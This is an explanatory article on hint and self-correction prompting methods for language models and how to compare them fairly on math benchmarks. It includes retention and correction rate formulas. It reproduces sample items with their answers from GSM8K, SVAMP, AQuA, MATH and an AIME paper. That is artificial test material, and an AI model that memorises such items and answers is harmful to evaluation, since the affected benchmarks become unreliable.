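# Progressive-hint and self-hint prompting of language models: design, evidence and fair comparison

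## What hint prompting is and why evaluators care about it

Hint prompting adds text to a question, called a hint, that is meant to steer a language model towards a solution. In the best-known versions, the model itself writes the hint. The appendix of *Progressive-Hint Prompting Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives an example. A shopkeeper cuts every price by 20% for one day. By what percentage must he then raise the prices to restore them? The model reasoned that the discounted price was 80% of the original, subtracted 80 from 100, and wrongly chose option (B), 20%. Zheng and colleagues then repeated the question and added, in brackets, that the answer was near to (B). The model wrote the discounted price as 0.8x, divided the original price by it, and correctly chose (C), 25%. On a third call, with both earlier answers as hints, it chose 25%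 again, and the procedure stopped because two answers in a row agreed.

Nobody had told the model that 20% was wrong, and the hint pointed to the wrong option. One cannot tell from a single exchange whether the hint helped or whether any second attempt would have done as well. Agreement between successive answers does not guarantee a right answer either. In another case from the same appendix, a basket holds 25 oranges, of which 1 is bad, 20% are unripe and 2 are sour, and the model has to count the good ones. The right answer is 17, but the model answered 2, then 17.2, then 17.2 again, which ended the procedure.

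### Prompts, decoding and scores

A prompt is all the text a user gives a model before it starts to write. A few-shot prompt contains solved examples before the real question, and a zero-shot prompt contains none. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, after computing a probability for every possible next token. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token, so the same prompt gives nearly the same answer every time. Sampling draws the next token at random according to those probabilities, so repeated calls can give different solutions.

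Hint methods build on chain-of-thought prompting (CoT), which gets the model to write out its reasoning before the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduced it by changing only the solved examples in a few-shot prompt. In one illustration, a cafeteria had 23 apples, used 20 and bought 6 more. The model answered 27 when the solved examples gave only answers. When they also spelled out the steps, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9.

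Two further tests checked whether the extra text alone improved accuracy. On grade-school word problems, Google's LaMDA model scored 6.5% when the examples in its prompt gave only answers and 14.3% when they also showed reasoning. It scored 6.4% when it wrote a row of dots in place of the reasoning and 6.1% when it wrote the reasoning after the answer, so the improvement depended on both the content of the reasoning and its placement before the answer.

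In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima (2022) replaced the solved examples with the sentence "Let's think step by step" before each answer, which beat plain zero-shot prompting by a wide margin. Complex CoT, the strongest starting point that Zheng and colleagues used, instead fills the prompt with longer worked examples.

Self-consistency is the main alternative to hint prompting for using extra model calls. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) replaces greedy decoding with sampling. The model solves the question several times independently, and the most common final answer is chosen. Since hint prompting also needs at least two calls per question, a voting baseline is often a fairer comparison than a single call.

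Accuracy is the share of questions that a model answers correctly. The gain of a method is its accuracy minus the accuracy of a stated baseline, measured in percentage points, which are easy to confuse with per cent. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, report a 28% relative improvement from a fifteen-fold increase in model size, where accuracy rose from 5.4% to 6.9%, a gain of 1.5 points. Zheng and colleagues write "4.6%" for a rise from 67.0% to 71.6%, which is a gain of 4.6 points.

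### The benchmarks

Most of the evidence on hint prompting comes from five sets of mathematics questions whose answers a script can check.

| Benchmark | Number of questions | Answer format | Sample item (answer) | Weight of one test question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | about 8,500, with 1,000 for testing | a number | Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies, and 16 people share them equally. How many does each person get? (6) | 0.1 points |
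| SVAMP | 1,000 | a number | Jack had 8 pens and Mary had 5. Jack gave 3 to Mary. How many does Jack have now? (5) | 0.1 points |
| AQuA | about 100,000, with 250 for testing | one of five options | Someone draws two cards together from a pack of 52. What is the probability that both are kings? (1/221) | 0.4 points |
| MATH | 12,500, with 5,000 for testing | a number or expression in a marked box | Tom has a red, a green and a blue marble and three identical yellow ones. How many different groups of two can he choose? (7) | 0.02 points |
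| AIME | 15 per paper, normally two papers a year up to 2026 | a whole number from 0 to 999 | Adding the integer k to 36, 300 and 596 gives the squares of three consecutive terms of an arithmetic series. Find k. (925) | 6.7 points on one paper |

The last column matters for reading small gains. A change of 0.4 points on AQuA is one question.

Nearly every paper on the subject uses GSM8K, a set of math word problems that take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) hired people to write the problems for *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. They estimate that fewer than 2% of the problems contain serious errors, so even a model that makes no mistakes may not get a perfect score.

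In *Are NLP Models really able to Solve Simple Math Word Problems?*, Patel, Bhattamishra and Goyal (2021) doubted older tests, so they deleted the question from word problems and kept only the story. The best solver still gave the expected answer to 77.7% of the items in one popular set. They then created SVAMP, a set of 1,000 variations on 100 simple problems, in which a small change of wording often changes the answer. For example, if the question about the pens concerns Mary instead of Jack, the answer is 8.

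AQuA, from *Program Induction by Rationale Generation* (2017), is a set of algebra questions in the style of graduate admission tests, many of them written by crowd workers. Random guessing gets about 20% of them right. Cobbe and colleagues criticize the repetitive templates and the poor quality control of the written solutions.

MATH is harder. Its problems come from American school competitions, and Hendrycks and colleagues gave 20 of them to university students. One who disliked mathematics got 40%, and a three-time gold medalist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 90%. One of the competitions is the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a three-hour paper for students who did well in an earlier round. The median entrant solved 6 of the 15 problems on each of the two 2026 papers.

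Most of these tests leave much less room for improvement than they did in 2023, when GPT-4 with Complex CoT and no hints scored 94.9% on GSM8K, 90.5% on SVAMP, 77.5% on AQuA and 50.4% on MATH, according to Zheng and colleagues. Newer models get nearly everything right on GSM8K, SVAMP and MATH, and the strongest current ones answer almost every AIME question correctly. AQuA's true ceiling is unclear because of doubts about its quality. A method cannot gain five points when the baseline misses only three, so a null result for a current model on GSM8K is very weak evidence about hints.

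### Kinds of hint

Hints vary independently in who supplies them and what they contain. Most confusion about hint prompting comes from looking only at the content.

| Content | The model supplies it | An outside source supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | its own earlier answer (Progressive-Hint Prompting) | an answer from the key, a person or a stronger model |
| Plan | its own plan (Self-Hint prompting) | a teacher's outline of the solution |
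| Relevant knowledge | a fact or key idea that it writes down first (Hint-before-Solving Prompting) | a formula from a textbook |
| Partial solution | steps from its own earlier attempt | the opening steps of the official solution |

*Self-Hint Prompting Improves Zero-shot Reasoning in Large Language Models via Reflective Cycle* (Chen, Tian and Jin, 2024) introduced the use of a plan as a hint, shown in the second row. The method gives the model its own earlier plan and tells it to look for errors. An answer hint, such as the bracketed "(B)" in the shopkeeper question, is the most compact kind because it contains a result and no reasoning.

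Who supplies a hint matters because an external hint can contain information the model lacks, while a self-generated hint contains nothing from outside the model. Hendrycks and colleagues tested both kinds of hint using solution text. When they gave a GPT-2 model with 0.7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) the official solution to each MATH problem with only the final answer missing, its accuracy rose from 6.4% to about 40%. When a larger GPT-2 wrote out its own solution before answering, its accuracy fell from 6.9% to 5.3%. Hendrycks and colleagues suspect a snowball effect, in which an early mistake derails everything after it. The models differ in size, and the smaller one had also trained on questions with partial solutions attached, but these differences alone are unlikely to explain a gain of more than 30 points in one case and a loss in the other.

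Some set-ups use external hints without appearing to. To save money, Zheng and colleagues propose getting the first answer from a powerful model and the later ones from cheaper models. This is sensible for a user who only wants correct answers, but for an evaluator it replaces a self-generated hint with an external one, so the cheaper model's score partly reflects the powerful model's ability. Worked examples in a few-shot prompt are external too, since people write them, but they show a method and a format and carry no information about the question under test.

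### Elicitation and capability

An evaluator wants to know what a model can do but sees only what it did under a particular prompt. Capability here means what a model can do with the best available prompting and tools. Elicitation means getting a model to show an ability it already has, without changing its weights.

Wei and colleagues use the word "elicit" in this sense, and their results show how large the gap can be. PaLM, the largest Google model they tested at 540 billion parameters, scored 17.9% on GSM8K when the examples in its prompt gave only answers. With the same weights, it scored 56.9% when given eight examples that included reasoning, and 58.6% when a calculator program also redid its arithmetic. Someone who had tried only the first prompt would have underestimated the model by at least 39 points, and 58.6% is only the best of three setups. As long as the prompt gives away nothing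 about the answer, a score is a lower bound on capability (apart from lucky guesses), and a better prompt may raise it.

The opposite mistake is to give a model information and then treat the resulting score as the model's own ability. The GPT-2 model scored about 40% on MATH problems when given the official solution, but only 6.4% without it.

AI developers and government testers use capability scores to judge what safeguards a model needs before release. If they prompt the model badly, users may later get it to do things that testers had concluded it couldn't do. If they help the model too much, they may restrict it for an ability it doesn't have.

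The same prompt can help one model and hurt another, so giving every model the same prompt does not solve the problem. With answer-only prompting, LaMDA at 137 billion parameters scored 25.5% on AQuA and PaLM at 540 billion scored 25.2%. With reasoning examples, LaMDA fell to 20.6% and PaLM rose to 35.8%. A tester would therefore have found the models about equal or 15 points apart, depending on the prompt. Very small models tend to do worse with chain-of-thought prompting. An 8-billion-parameter LaMDA fell from 3.2% to 1.6% on GSM8K, writing what Wei and colleagues describe as fluent but illogical reasoning.

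Self-hint prompting adds new instructions and extra model calls along with the hint, and a gain may come from either of those rather than from the hint. The method therefore may not be pure elicitation, even though all of the hint's content comes from the model.

### Before and after reasoning models

The hint methods date from 2023 and 2024, and their designers built them for models that reasoned at length only when prompted. Zheng and colleagues tested two versions of OpenAI's text-davinci model, GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. Chen and colleagues tested text-davinci-003 and GPT-3.5-Turbo. In September 2024 OpenAI presented o1, a reasoning model, which is a model trained to produce a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Many leading models since then work this way, so part of what CoT and hint prompts once added now happens without them.

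In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) gave eight reasoning models 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test under three prompts: the bare question, detailed instructions for step-by-step analysis, and an instruction to reply with a single letter. GPT-5 scored 98.8% with the bare question and 98.6% with each of the other two prompts. Switching off its built-in reasoning lowered its score to 95.5%, a far bigger change than any prompt wording produced.

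GPT-5 scored so close to the maximum that better instructions could barely improve its result. A small 7-billion-parameter model in the study had more than 40 points of room to improve, but it scored 56.7%, 57.9% and 56.6%, differences too small to distinguish from chance. This is evidence that the wording of a request affects reasoning models less. The study does not show whether they also gain less from a hint, because none of Ku's prompts contained one and the questions were not mathematical.

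## How the methods work, step by step

Kyle buys a book for $19.50, which is 25% off the original price. What was the original price? The answer is $26, because $19.50 is 75% of $26. *Get an A in Math* (Wu, Jiang and Shen, 2024) includes a run in which a model treated the $19.50 as the discount, divided it by 0.25 and answered 78.

The problem is small enough to work through with four hint methods. The last example, which uses Progressive Rectification Prompting, comes from Wu and colleagues' paper. The model's replies in the other three are invented to show what goes into each prompt and when each procedure stops, so they are not evidence that the methods work.

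### Feeding back the answer

Progressive-Hint Prompting needs two few-shot prompts. The base prompt is an ordinary one, such as CoT or Complex CoT. The hint prompt has the same solved questions, but each question ends with a hint and each solution starts by repeating it. The procedure then has four steps:

1. Add the question to the base prompt and record the model's final answer. This is the base answer.
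2. Add the question to the hint prompt, followed by "(Hint: The answer is near to ...)" with the base answer filled in.
3. If the new answer equals the one just before it, stop and return it.
4. If not, add the new answer to the end of the hint, ask again with the hint prompt, and go back to step 3.

The solved examples all end with "The answer is" and a result, so a script can usually extract the model's answer without another model call. The script has to ignore units, because the model may write "145 seconds" in one round and only the number in the next.

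For Kyle's book, the base answer is 78, so the second prompt ends with "(Hint: The answer is near to 78)". Suppose the model now writes that 75% of the original price is 19.5 and answers 26. The two answers differ, so the third prompt ends with "(Hint: The answer is near to 78, 26)". If the model answers 26 again, the loop stops after three calls. But if the model had repeated 78 on the second call, the loop would have stopped there and returned the wrong price.

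The method stops when an answer matches the previous one, so every question takes at least two calls, which Zheng and colleagues list as a limitation. When they combine the method with self-consistency, each round is a vote over several samples, so using ten samples per vote requires at least twenty in total. Their rule sets no maximum number of rounds. GPT-3.5-Turbo averaged 2.3 calls per question on GSM8K and 3.7 on MATH, and it sometimes refused to answer once the hint listed more than ten numbers.

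A run from the paper's appendix shows that the method carries forward the model's answers but not its working. Two relay teams race, one finishing in 220 seconds and the other in 222, and the question is by how many seconds the faster team wins. The model's answers were −2, 145, −2, 2 and 2. The first reply had both times right and only got the sign wrong. The second prompt included the −2 but none of that working, and the model miscalculated the slower team's time as 75 seconds. The third answer matched the first, but the loop continued because it stops only when two consecutive answers match. That happened on the fifth call, when the model repeated the correct answer of 2.

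#### Why the examples contain right and wrong hints

The user does not know whether the base answer is right, so the solved examples must prepare the model for both cases. Zheng and colleagues use eight examples for most word problems. Two have only a right hint, four have only wrong ones, and two have one of each. In one example, a grove has 15 trees and workers plant more until there are 21. The hint is 6, which is correct. In another, 3 cars are in a parking lot and 2 more arrive. The hint is "10, 8", but the solution is 3 + 2 = 5.

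The model might learn to copy the hint if every hint in the examples were right, or to avoid it and abandon a good base answer if every hint were wrong. With a mixture, solving the question fits all the examples, while neither habit does. The words "near to" mean little here, since one example gives 20 as the hint for an answer of 29. Zheng and colleagues compared the mixture with prompts that had only correct or only incorrect hints, and the mixture had the highest average accuracy with Complex CoT.

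The separate base prompt avoids a problem that Zheng and colleagues found when they left the hint empty. GPT-3.5-Turbo returned a request for the missing hint instead of an answer, and text-davinci-003 made up a hint. But changing prompts makes the second answer harder to interpret. Under greedy decoding, a new answer normally comes from a change in the prompt. Both the question's hint and all the solved examples change between the first and second calls, so either could explain an improvement. From the third call on, the only difference is the longer list of answers. Zheng and colleagues also tested a version that uses one merged set of examples for every call, which would be better for isolating the effect of the hint.

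#### Other procedures under the same name

*From Harm to Help* (2025) uses a different version of Progressive-Hint Prompting as a comparison method for reasoning models. Each new prompt starts with "Here are your previous attempts:", lists the answer from each round without the model's hidden reasoning, and ends with "Please try again." The procedure allows at most three retries, and the reported score is the best one from any round.

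The last choice matters most because picking the best round requires the answer key, which Zheng and colleagues never use to stop the loop or choose an answer. Users without the key couldn't pick the best round this way, so the score may be higher than the method would achieve in practice. Hint Marginalization and Multi-round Thinking, two later methods, also feed earlier answers back to the model, but they are separate methods with their own rules.

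### Feeding back the plan

Self-Hint prompting is a zero-shot method that first has the model write a plan before solving the problem. This technique comes from *Plan-and-Solve Prompting* (2023) and was meant to reduce calculation errors, missing steps and misreadings in zero-shot CoT. *Plan-and-Solve Prompting* left refining the plan to future work, and Chen and colleagues added that step.

The first prompt contains the question, the instruction "Let's first understand the problem and devise a plan to solve the problem", and a request to carry out the plan step by step. A second prompt adds "Therefore, the answer is" to the end of the model's output to get a clean final answer.

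In the next round, the prompt contains the question, the plan and the new instruction "Pay attention to Comprehension and Reasoning, check out errors and revise the plan", and again ends with a request to carry out the plan step by step. The model writes a revised plan and a new answer. If this answer matches the previous one, the procedure stops. If not, the revised plan replaces the old one in the prompt and the model tries again. After five revisions without agreement, the method uses the latest answer.

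For Kyle's book, the first plan might set 25% of the original price equal to $19.50 and divide by 0.25, which gives 78. The second prompt contains that plan and the instruction to look for errors. Suppose the model corrects the plan by setting 75% of the original price equal to the $19.50 Kyle paid, and gets 26. A third round starts from the revised plan. If it also gives 26, the procedure stops after three solving calls and three short calls to extract the answer.

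The plan shows where the error was, which is its advantage over an answer hint such as 78. The disadvantage is that the model also sees its old misreading again and may accept it.

In the examples Chen and colleagues print, the "plan" also contains calculations. In one, the model must find Josh's profit after he buys a house for $80,000 and spends $50,000 on repairs that raise its value by 150%. The model's first plan took the new value to be 150% of $80,000, or $120,000, and arrived at a loss of $10,000. With the full instruction, the revised plan added the 150% increase to the original value, which gave a new value of $200,000 and the correct profit of $70,000. When Chen and colleagues removed the sentence about comprehension and reasoning from the instruction, the model applied the 150% to the repair costs and got $25,000.

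Anyone rerunning the method has to decide how much of such an output counts as the plan. If they keep the final line, the next prompt also contains an answer hint. The template has a slot only for the plan, but calculations like Josh's can reveal the result anyway.

Chen and colleagues based the wording of the instruction on an analysis of the model's mistakes on the first 100 GSM8K test problems. With Plan-and-Solve prompting, the model got 37 wrong. They classed 23 of these as failures to understand the problem and 14 as missing or faulty steps. They later scored their method on the whole test set, including the problems they had used to design the prompt. This could favor it slightly over prompts that other people wrote earlier.

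The design follows the learning cycle that the educational theorist David Kolb published in 1984, in which people have an experience, reflect on it, form a general idea and try it out. Chen and colleagues loosely match these stages to the model's training, its first plan and answer, the search for errors, and the new attempt. The analogy explains the names of the steps, but the model does not learn as a person would, because its weights stay the same and it starts each question with no memory of the last one.

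### Writing a hint before any answer

In *Hint-before-Solving Prompting* (Fu, Huangfu and colleagues, 2024), the model writes a hint before it produces any answer. The method uses a few-shot prompt in which every example has a question, a hint and a solution. In one example, Shawn has five toys and gets two from each parent. The hint is to start with the original number and add what each parent gave, and the solution calculates 5 + 4 = 9. The new question comes after the examples. In the basic version, the model writes the hint and solution in one output, so the method takes a single call.

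For Kyle's book, the model might write the hint that the price after a 25% discount is 75% of the original price. It would then divide 19.5 by 0.75 and get 26. If it instead wrote that the price paid is 25% of the original, it would probably divide by 0.25 and get 78, and there would be no later round to correct the mistake.

Fu and colleagues describe a case in which the hint supplied a missing step. Jill earns $20 an hour as a teacher and $30 an hour as a cheerleading coach. She teaches 35 hours and coaches 15 hours a week, for 50 weeks a year. With ordinary CoT, the model multiplied hours by weeks, left out the hourly pay and gave her annual salary as $2,500. With Hint-before-Solving Prompting, it first wrote a hint to find her weekly pay from each job, add the two and multiply by the number of weeks. It then calculated $1,150 a week and the correct annual salary of $57,500.

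This hint is a short plan. Other hints contain a fact, as when the model answered a question about how far a point on a fan blade travels by first writing that the distance is the circumference of the point's circular path times the number of rotations. Fu and colleagues count both kinds as hints, along with general analysis of the question. The method therefore overlaps with planning, and also with CoT, since the model writes the hint and then the solution. The main new element is the instruction, given through examples, to put the useful idea first.

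The two-stage version separates these parts into two calls. The first produces only a hint, and the second receives the question with that hint and produces the solution. This requires an extra call but lets a researcher inspect or replace the hint. Fu and colleagues used this version to give weaker models hints from GPT-4, so those runs test external hints.

In Progressive-Hint Prompting, the hint is an answer from an earlier attempt, while in Hint-before-Solving Prompting, the model produces an idea as a hint before attempting the problem. "Hint-before-Solving Prompting" instead distinguishes the methods by saying that its hints come from the model itself while the older method uses earlier predictions. This distinction is less clear because those predictions normally come from the model too.

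### Rejecting answers that fail a check

Wu and colleagues object that "the answer is near to 78" is bad advice when 78 is wrong. Progressive Rectification Prompting therefore checks an answer before deciding what to do with it. Like Self-Hint prompting, it uses no solved examples:

1. Ask the question with "Let's think step by step" and record the answer.
2. Choose a number in the question at random and replace it with X. Add "Suppose the answer is ... What is X?" with the recorded answer filled in.
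3. If the model recovers the hidden number, stop and return the recorded answer.
4. If not, add the answer to a list of rejected ones. Ask the original question again with "(The answer is likely not ...)", fill in the list, record the new answer and go back to step 2.

The procedure allows up to five rounds of checking and correcting, after which it uses the latest answer as the final one. As Wu and colleagues describe it, the procedure does not check that last answer. Each solving call needs a short second call to get the result in numerals without units.

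In the printed run on Kyle's book, the hidden number was 19.5, and the model had to work out what Kyle paid if the original price was $78. It subtracted 25% of 78, which is 19.5, from 78 and got 58.5. This did not match the hidden number, so 78 went on the list. When told that the answer was likely not 78, the model answered 26, which was right even though one of its equations was wrong. In the next check, it took 75% of 26 and got 19.5, which matched, so the procedure stopped after four solving calls.

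The wrong answer, 78, almost passed the first check. As an intermediate step, the model calculated 25% of 78 and got 19.5, the number it had to recover. If it had again confused the discount with the price paid, it would have stopped there and accepted 78. The check can catch a mistake that the model makes only when solving the problem, but a model that misreads the question the same way when checking may confirm its own error.

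A correct answer can also fail the check. If the hidden number does not affect the result, the model cannot infer it from the answer. The prompt lets the model reply "Unknown" in that case, but "Unknown" does not match the hidden number, so under the published rule the correct answer is still added to the list of answers to avoid. *Large Language Models are Better Reasoners with Self-Verification* (2022), the source of the masking technique, had already warned against choosing the number at random for this reason.

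A successor called ProCo tries to avoid the problem by finding the sentence closest in meaning to the question and hiding a number from that sentence (Wu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024, *Large Language Models Can Self-Correct with Key Condition Verification*). ProCo also stops if a corrected answer equals the previous one, so it combines the check with the agreement rule of Progressive-Hint Prompting.

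#### The reported improvement

With text-davinci-003, Progressive Rectification Prompting raised average accuracy on eight sets of word problems to 90.5%, from 77.3% with a single zero-shot CoT attempt. The gains were 22.4 and 24.6 points on the two sets that contain an irrelevant sentence in every problem, and averaged 9.7 points on the other six. In one such problem, Amy puts 250 candies into baskets of ten, and the irrelevant sentence says that Ada ate 25 more cookies than Amy. With Progressive-Hint Prompting, the model subtracted the 25 and answered 23 baskets, while with Progressive Rectification Prompting it correctly answered 25.

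On two of the sets, Wu and colleagues also ran the fairer baseline, self-consistency, with ten samples per question:

| Method | GSM8K | SVAMP |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CoT, one attempt | 60.8% | 74.3% |
| Zero-shot CoT, vote over ten samples | 70.7% | 81.7% |
| Progressive Rectification Prompting | 73.6% | 86.2% |

On GSM8K, the gain shrinks from 12.8 points over a single attempt to 2.9 over the vote. The method averaged 3.37 rounds of checking and correcting on that set, or roughly seven or eight solving calls, so its compute is much closer to the vote's than to a single attempt's. These results suggest that the check and the list of rejected answers help, but that repeated sampling can provide most of the 12.8-point gain.

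The 90.5% also depends on an odd jump in accuracy on GSM-ICM-1K, one of the sets with irrelevant sentences. Accuracy there was 62.5% at the start, 70.6% after four rounds and 87.1% after five. The procedure is the same in the fourth and fifth rounds, and Wu and colleagues do not explain the jump. That part of the result would need an independent rerun before it could carry much weight.

### The four procedures compared

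The table includes only calls in which the model solves a problem, not the short extra calls that Self-Hint and Progressive Rectification Prompting use to extract answers. Including those calls raises the minimum for each method from two to four.

| Method | Carried forward | Discarded | What ends the procedure | Minimum solving calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progressive-Hint Prompting | all earlier answers | the reasoning behind them | two consecutive answers agree | 2 |
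| Self-Hint prompting | the latest plan, often with calculations | older plans | two consecutive answers agree, or five revisions | 2 |
| Hint-before-Solving Prompting | the hint | nothing, since there is no earlier attempt | the model finishes its solution | 1, or 2 in the two-stage version |
| Progressive Rectification Prompting | the list of rejected answers | earlier reasoning and the working of each check | the model recovers the hidden number, or five rounds pass | 2 |

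All three methods make at least two calls. In Progressive-Hint and Self-Hint prompting, the second call is another attempt at the question. In Progressive Rectification Prompting, it checks the first answer, and the model attempts the question again only if the check fails. Self-Hint prompting makes at most six solving calls and Progressive Rectification Prompting at most eleven, while Progressive-Hint Prompting has no fixed limit.

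Calls also differ in length, because Progressive-Hint Prompting sends a full set of solved examples every time, while the two zero-shot methods send none. A low average number of calls does not by itself mean that a method is working well, because the agreement rule also stops when the model repeats a mistake.

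## Theory: when feeding an answer back raises accuracy

A hinted round can change a model's accuracy in two ways: the model may correct a wrong answer, or it may abandon a right one. The retention rate, s, is the share of right answers that stay right in the next round. The correction rate, f, is the share of wrong answers that become right. If accuracy before the round is a, accuracy after it is

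a·s + (1 − a)·f

Suppose a model gets 670 of 1,000 questions right (a = 0.67), with s = 0.98 and f = 0.18. It keeps about 657 of its right answers and corrects about 59 of its 330 wrong ones. It then has about 716 right answers, so its accuracy rises by 4.6 points to 0.716.

These values of s and f are illustrative, not measured. They reproduce the rise from 67.0% to 71.6% that Zheng and colleagues reported, but so would s = 1 and f = 0.14, with no right answers lost. Accuracy before and after a round is not enough to work out the two rates. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, illustrates this with a published trial in which GPT-4 reviewed its own answers to 200 GSM8K questions and fell from 191 right to 183. GPT-4 may have corrected none of its nine wrong answers and spoiled 8 right ones, or corrected all nine and spoiled 17, or anything in between. To find the rates, an evaluator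 has to record the result for each question in both rounds.

A round raises accuracy only if the model corrects more answers than it loses:

(1 − a)·f > a·(1 − s)

In the example, the model corrects 5.9% of all questions and loses 1.3%.

### The limit of repeated rounds

If s and f are the same in every round, the formula can be applied repeatedly. Accuracy in the example goes from 0.67 to 0.716, 0.753 and 0.782, and each step is smaller than the last. It stops changing when corrections and losses are equal, which happens at

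L = f / (1 − s + f)

Here L is 0.18 / 0.20, or 0.90. Each hinted round multiplies the distance to L by s − f, which is 0.80 here, so a model that starts 23 points below L is 18.4 points below it after one round and 14.7 after two. After t hinted rounds, accuracy is L − (s − f)^t · (L − a), where a is the starting accuracy. L does not depend on a, so a model that starts above L loses accuracy as the rounds go on.

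Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derived the same result in different symbols. They call the retention rate the Confidence Level (CL), the correction rate the Critique Score (CS), the limit Upp and the shrinking factor α, which gives

Acc_t = Upp − α^t · (Upp − Acc_0)

The derivation assumes that each prompt contains only the latest answer, so earlier answers have no direct influence, and that CL and CS stay constant from round to round. Progressive-Hint Prompting breaks the first assumption because its hint lists every earlier answer. Self-Hint prompting feeds back a plan, and two plans that lead to the same wrong answer may not be equally easy to repair.

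To test the theory, Yang and colleagues estimated the rates from one round, predicted the whole curve, and then ran five rounds with a prompt that asked the question again. They used eight models and eight datasets, though not every combination, and judged the fit by plotting the predicted and actual curves together. The curves are close. This is better evidence than a curve fitted to all five rounds, because the prediction did not use the later rounds.

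The limit that accuracy approaches depends on the prompt as well as the model and the questions. When the prompt was "Are you sure?", Llama3-8B changed so many right answers on GSM8K to wrong ones that its accuracy fell towards a limit below its starting point.

Experimenters can inflate published results by using the answer key to stop as soon as the model is right. No right answer is then lost, so s equals 1, and accuracy climbs towards 100% as long as the model has some chance of correcting each error. With the example's correction rate, accuracy would reach 88% after five hinted rounds, compared with 82% without the key. The extra points come from the key, because the model is no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

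### Why gains shrink as accuracy rises

A more accurate model has fewer wrong answers to correct and more right answers that it could change to wrong ones. In the table, only the starting accuracy varies, while s stays at 0.98 and f at 0.18.

| Starting accuracy | Corrected, share of all questions | Lost, share of all questions | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9.0% | 1.0% | +8.0 |
| 67% | 5.9% | 1.3% | +4.6 |
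| 80% | 3.6% | 1.6% | +2.0 |
| 90% | 1.8% | 1.8% | 0 |
| 95% | 0.9% | 1.9% | −1.0 |

Accuracy stays the same when the correction rate is a/(1 − a) times the loss rate, 1 − s. Reitich points out that this multiplier is 3 at 75% accuracy and 19 at 95%. A model that starts at 95% and loses more than one in nineteen of its right answers can't gain, even if it corrects every wrong one.

Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, asked 29 models with downloadable weights to revise their answers once, then measured the share of wrong answers corrected and the share of right answers lost. Two of the results have the same correction rate, 35%. Llama-3.1-8B lost 19% of its right answers on GSM8K, but its accuracy rose by 25.5 points because it had started at 17%. Llama-3.1-70B lost only 5% of its right answers on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, but its accuracy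 still fell by 1.1 points from 89%.

The 17% start is suspiciously low. Pal, Chételat and colleagues (2024) recorded 76.6% on GSM8K for the older Llama-3-8B with ordinary CoT in *Hint Marginalization for Improved Reasoning in Large Language Models*. Zhang's first prompt probably lowered the model's accuracy. If so, much of the 25.5 points may come from a second chance to answer properly. The formula counts such a recovery as a correction, whatever its cause.

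Phi-4-reasoning-plus started closer to the ceiling on GSM8K, with 1,220 right answers and 99 wrong ones. It corrected 27 of the wrong answers but lost 31 of the right ones, a net loss of four, even though its rates of correction and loss were about as good as those in the table. About half of its first attempts had hit a length limit, so the unrestricted model's rates may differ.

In real models, these rates change as accuracy improves. According to *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), 62% of GPT-3.5's errors were calculation slips, compared with 22% for a stronger DeepSeek model, whose errors were more often in how it set up the problem. Careful checking can find a slip, but fixing a wrong set-up usually requires a new approach. If f falls as a rises, gains shrink faster than in the table. A stronger model may also be less likely to change its right answers, which would offset some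 of this.

### Why later rounds disappoint

The formula treats all wrong answers as equally easy to correct. Suppose instead that the 330 wrong answers in the first example are of two kinds. On 99 questions the model made a slip, which it corrects 60% of the time. The other 231 are too hard for it to ever get right. In the first hinted round, the model still corrects about 59 of the 330 wrong answers, or 18%, and accuracy rises to 71.6% as before.

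In the next round, only 53 of the 284 answers that are still wrong are on questions that the model can solve, so the correction rate drops from 18% to 11%. It keeps falling in later rounds as fewer easy corrections remain.

| Hinted rounds | Accuracy predicted from the average rates | Accuracy with two kinds of question |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67.0% | 67.0% |
| 1 | 71.6% | 71.6% |
| 2 | 75.3% | 73.3% |
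| 3 | 78.2% | 74.0% |
| 5 | 82.5% | 74.4% |
| Limit | 90.0% | 74.4% |

Rates measured in one round would give a predicted limit almost 16 points too high. Average rates overestimate the limit when the early gains come mostly from questions that are easy to correct. They can also underestimate it if the model easily abandons some of its right answers, because it loses those first and the retention rate among the rest goes up.

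Reitich tested how well average rates carry over from one step to the next, using arithmetic problems with one to five layers of nested operations. Mistral solved each problem again after seeing a solution by Llama 3.2, and Qwen 2.5 then checked the answer and replaced it if it seemed wrong. Predictions based on average rates for the two steps were 10.7 points too high on the most deeply nested problems and up to 6.5 points too low on the simpler ones. Using separate rates for each kind of problem cut the error on the most deeply nested problems to 6.2 points. The averages therefore hid differences in difficulty, although the hints came from other models and the two steps differed.

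The evidence from repeated self-revision is mixed. Yang and colleagues found that both rates stayed nearly constant over several rounds with Llama3-8B, which suggests that this effect was small in their tests. When they artificially set the initial accuracy to values from 0% to 100%, the model ended at the same accuracy each time. This supports the idea of a limit but does not show that all questions share the same rates, because a mixture of questions, each with its own limit, would also end at the same accuracy from any starting point.

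Other studies found that progress stopped early. In *Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (2025), accuracy generally levelled off after one or two rounds. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) reports that the information gained from each further revision fell almost to zero after the first. Either a mixture of easy and hard questions or a model that had settled into repeating itself would produce this pattern.

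One remedy is to apply the formula to each question separately. *MarkovScale* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains small networks to predict each question's starting chance of a right answer and its two rates. It asks for a revision only when the starting chance is below that question's own limit. Training requires earlier runs on questions with known answers, which an evaluator may not have.

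### What majority voting converges on

Self-consistency samples several answers to the same prompt without feeding any of them back, so each sample has the same chance of being correct on a given question. Extra samples only make it clearer which answer the model gives most often.

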